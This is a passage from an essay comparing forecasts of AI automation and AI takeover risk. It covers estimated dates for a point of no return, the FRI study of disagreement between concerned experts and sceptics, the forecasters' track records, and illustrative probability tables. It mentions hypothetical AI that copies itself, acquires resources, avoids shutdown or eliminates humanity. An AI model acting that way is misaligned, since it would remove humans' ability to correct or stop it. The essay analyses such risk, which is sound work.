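These statements are consistent. Suppose three futures are equally likely, with full automation in 2028, 2031 or 2035. If AI takes another five years to beat all humans in the first future and one year in the other two, it beats them in 2033, 2032 or 2036. The median date is then 2031 for full automation and 2033 for beating all humans, two years apart, although the median gap is one year.

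Alexander comes closest to forecasting when AI could take over. In *My AI Opinions* he estimates when we would reach the point of no return, by which he means the point when humans could no longer plausibly stop an AI that wanted to eliminate them. He gives a 25% chance that this comes less than three years after AI can do 90% of knowledge work, and a 50% chance within ten years.

If the two parts of his forecast were independent, there would be about a 6% chance (0.25 × 0.25) that AI could do this work by 2027 and that the point of no return followed within three years, possibly as late as 2030. But the two are probably linked, because recursive self-improvement would make AI arrive earlier and shorten the time to the point of no return. If the chance of a gap of three years or less rose to 50% when AI arrived by 2027, the combined chance would be about 12%. The chance of a takeover would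 be lower than either figure, because an AI that could eliminate humanity might not do so.

### Where they disagree

Kokotajlo and Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, disagree mainly about whether AI can keep accelerating its own research on a fixed supply of chips. Erdil told Patel that the evidence wasn't strong enough to justify much confidence that it can. Kokotajlo thinks full automation of AI research is slightly more likely than not in 2027, and that progress will then probably accelerate a lot. He also expects current weaknesses, such as AI's need for huge amounts of data, to disappear fairly quickly after that.

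They don't think the difference between 20% and 50% is very large. Both think even 20% is high enough that society needs a serious plan. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, though, so he expects society to have much more time to make one.

Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He changed his mind after AI solved hundreds of hard mathematical problems, because he decided that the same skills were even better suited to AI research. According to Patel, mathematicians value a proof partly for the new ideas it gives them, while an AI company mostly wants to know whether a change makes its model better, so persistent trial and error is more useful to the company.

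Toby Ord objects that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or find new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI didn't need those abilities to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. This is a strong reply for problems that someone has already stated clearly, but it doesn't show that AI can decide which problem to work on, or that companies can check every important research result as easily as a proof.

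The AI researcher Nathan Lambert accepts much of the evidence for fast progress but rejects Patel's conclusion. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Lambert (2026) agrees that AI will be superhuman within a few years at the engineering needed to train models on many chips. He expects this to make experiments far easier, but not to make the models dramatically different in nature. On this view, an AI company could automate much of its work and still not build a model that comes close to the capability bar.

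Some of the best-known sceptics make an exception for recursive self-improvement. Arvind Narayanan argued in July that AI would behave like earlier technologies unless there was a discontinuity, and named recursive self-improvement as a possible cause. He also said that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work (*What will be left for us to work on?*, AI as Normal Technology, 2026). So evidence that AI research was accelerating sharply should move him closer to Kokotajlo's view on the pace of progress, though they could still disagree about how quickly AI would gain power outside the laboratory.

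Prakash Narayanan's zero depends on competition between AI systems, so neither slower nor faster progress would change it much.

### An attempt to settle the disagreement

In a study published in 2024, FRI tested whether discussion could resolve disagreements like these. It brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk. The concerned participants were all experts in relevant fields, and the sceptics were mostly superforecasters. They discussed the arguments and looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds about the risk by 2100.

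Afterwards, the median forecast probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20% in the concerned group and 0.12% among the sceptics. Neither group had moved much towards the other. The study counted only extinction or an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation as an existential catastrophe, which would exclude many takeovers in which people survived.

One of the best questions they found was whether independent evaluators would conclude by 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. But FRI expected the answer to close only about one percentage point of the 20-point gap, because the participants disagreed about too many other things, including how quickly society would respond.

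The two groups' long-run forecasts were much closer. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low wellbeing within the next thousand years, and the concerned group gave 40%. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how soon serious harm might happen. Evidence about the pace of progress is directly relevant to that question, but the study ended in 2023, long before METR's findings.

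### How accurate have these people been?

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) treated 2027 as the most likely single year for AI that could do essentially any mental work, but their median dates were somewhat later, a distinction many readers missed. A forecaster could, for example, give 5% to 2026, 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028, 10% to 2029 and spread the other 50% over later years. The most likely year would then be 2027, but the cumulative probability would not reach 50% until the end of 2029.

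At the start of 2026, the AI Futures Project pushed back its forecasts to the early 2030s for AI that writes code without human help and to 2034 for superintelligence, according to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. Kokotajlo wrote that things seemed to be going "somewhat slower than the AI 2027 scenario".

By April the forecasters were moving back towards earlier dates. Kokotajlo moved his median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. This is the point at which a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. According to the AI Futures Project, newly tested models and a better version of METR's test had convinced the forecasters that the length of task AI could complete was doubling about every four months, rather than every five and a half as they had previously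 estimated.

Kokotajlo also lowered his requirement for an Automated Coder. He had thought it would need to complete tasks that take a person three years, at 80% reliability, but after seeing Claude Opus 4.6 he reduced this to one year. If task length doubles every four months, that change alone brings his forecast forward by about six months. A large part of his revision therefore came from lowering the requirement, and the rest came from faster progress.

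In November, Lifland changed his median for an SAR from about 2030 to 2027 because of METR's report. The forecasters deserve credit for publishing their numbers and changing them when the evidence changed. But their dates moved by years, in both directions, within about ten months. Another surprising report could move them again, so 2027 is not settled.

Sceptics and cautious forecasters have mostly erred by expecting too little of AI. In its 2022 tournament, FRI asked when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. The median expert said 2030 and the median superforecaster said 2035. AI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

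Greenblatt was worried about AI but still underestimated its progress. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, he extended METR's trend and predicted that AI would succeed at 16-hour tasks half the time by the end of 2026. By May, METR estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview could do at least that. thezvi points out that Greenblatt also expected a smaller speed-up of AI research in 2026 than METR found.

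The programmer Andrej Karpathy said in October 2025 that it would take another decade to make AI agents work. Two months later he tried some new coding agents and wrote that he had "never felt this much behind as a programmer", as quoted in 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026). Christiano also greatly underestimated how fast AI would move, and in remarks reprinted by thezvi (2026) he called this the most obvious way he has been wrong.

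People who expected human-level AI soon also have a long record of failed predictions. In 1965 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a person could. Early in 2025 Amodei said AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. He says this came true at Anthropic, but it didn't happen across the industry. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* (thezvi, 2026) calls the prediction clearly wrong.

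Anthropic also predicted that AI would match Nobel Prize winners in most fields by late 2026 or early 2027. In autumn 2025 Greenblatt gave this a 6% chance. He worked out the milestones it would require, including full automation of research engineering by December 2026. METR's study suggests AI was still well short of that in October, so Anthropic's prediction appears to be behind schedule. Redwood Research set the start of July 2027 as the date for declaring it false.

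These records favour forecasters who expect faster progress on how soon AI will pass a well-defined test, but favour those who expect slower progress on how soon it will do whole jobs. A takeover forecast depends on both, and also on what AI would try to do with its abilities, which nobody has a record of predicting. In its tournament, FRI found no clear relationship between people's accuracy on short-term questions and how much long-term risk they saw, so being right about the Olympiad isn't much reason to trust someone's estimate of extinction risk.

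Agreement among the worried forecasters is also weaker evidence than five independent forecasts would be, because they rely on the same report and on each other. Alexander mostly defers to the AI Futures Project. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, helped Patel research and write his November essay. Mother Jones points out that Christiano is married to Ajeya Cotra of METR, who has given similar warnings. These ties don't make the forecasters wrong.

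Outsiders also can't judge some of the evidence. According to Hot Air, an Anthropic employee told Patel that he expected AI to beat humans at AI research within nine months, and that he had inside information he couldn't discuss.

The coming year should at least show whether Kokotajlo's or Erdil's forecast is closer. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027. Erdil told Patel he expects AI that can beat any video game on Steam, an online games shop, and control robots that do simple chores like folding laundry at about human speed. If robots can do such chores and people are still running AI research, Erdil will have been closer.

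### How much the total risk moves

A reader who doesn't fully trust any of these forecasters can still work out how much a slowdown or a higher bar would matter. The next table gives invented probabilities of a takeover by the end of 2028 in four situations. The slowdown can have any cause, and a high bar means a takeover requires much more capability than Christiano expects.

| | Low bar | High bar |
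|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | 40% | 10% |
| Slowdown | 8% | 1% |

Suppose there is a 40% chance of a slowdown and a 50% chance that the bar is high, and that the two are independent. The total risk is the average of the four cells, weighted by how likely each situation is:

0.6 × 0.5 × 40% + 0.6 × 0.5 × 10% + 0.4 × 0.5 × 8% + 0.4 × 0.5 × 1% ≈ 17%.

| Chance of a slowdown | Chance of a high bar | Total risk by the end of 2028 |
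|---|---|---|
| 40% | 50% | 17% |
| 70% | 50% | 11% |
| 40% | 80% | 11% |
| 70% | 80% | 6% |
| 90% | 90% | 3% |

The case with no slowdown and a low bar contributes 12 points of the 17% total risk. Making either a slowdown or a high bar 30 points more likely removes about a third of the total. Governments and companies can reduce the danger by choosing to slow down, and better defences can reduce it by raising the bar. But a new argument that the bar is high only changes what people believe about the danger.

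The two protections reduce risk less if they tend to occur together. With a high bar, AI might cause several alarming failures before it could take over, and those failures might provoke a slowdown. Suppose a slowdown has a 70% chance if the bar is high and only a 10% chance if it is low. The overall chance of a slowdown is still 40%, but the total risk rises from 17% to 20%, because the slowdown mostly happens when the bar is high and the risk is already lower.

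Even 90% confidence in both protections leaves a 3% risk in this example, far above the FRI sceptics' 0.12% for the whole century. To get close to their number, someone would also have to lower the percentages inside the four cells, for instance because they doubt that a capable AI would try to take over.
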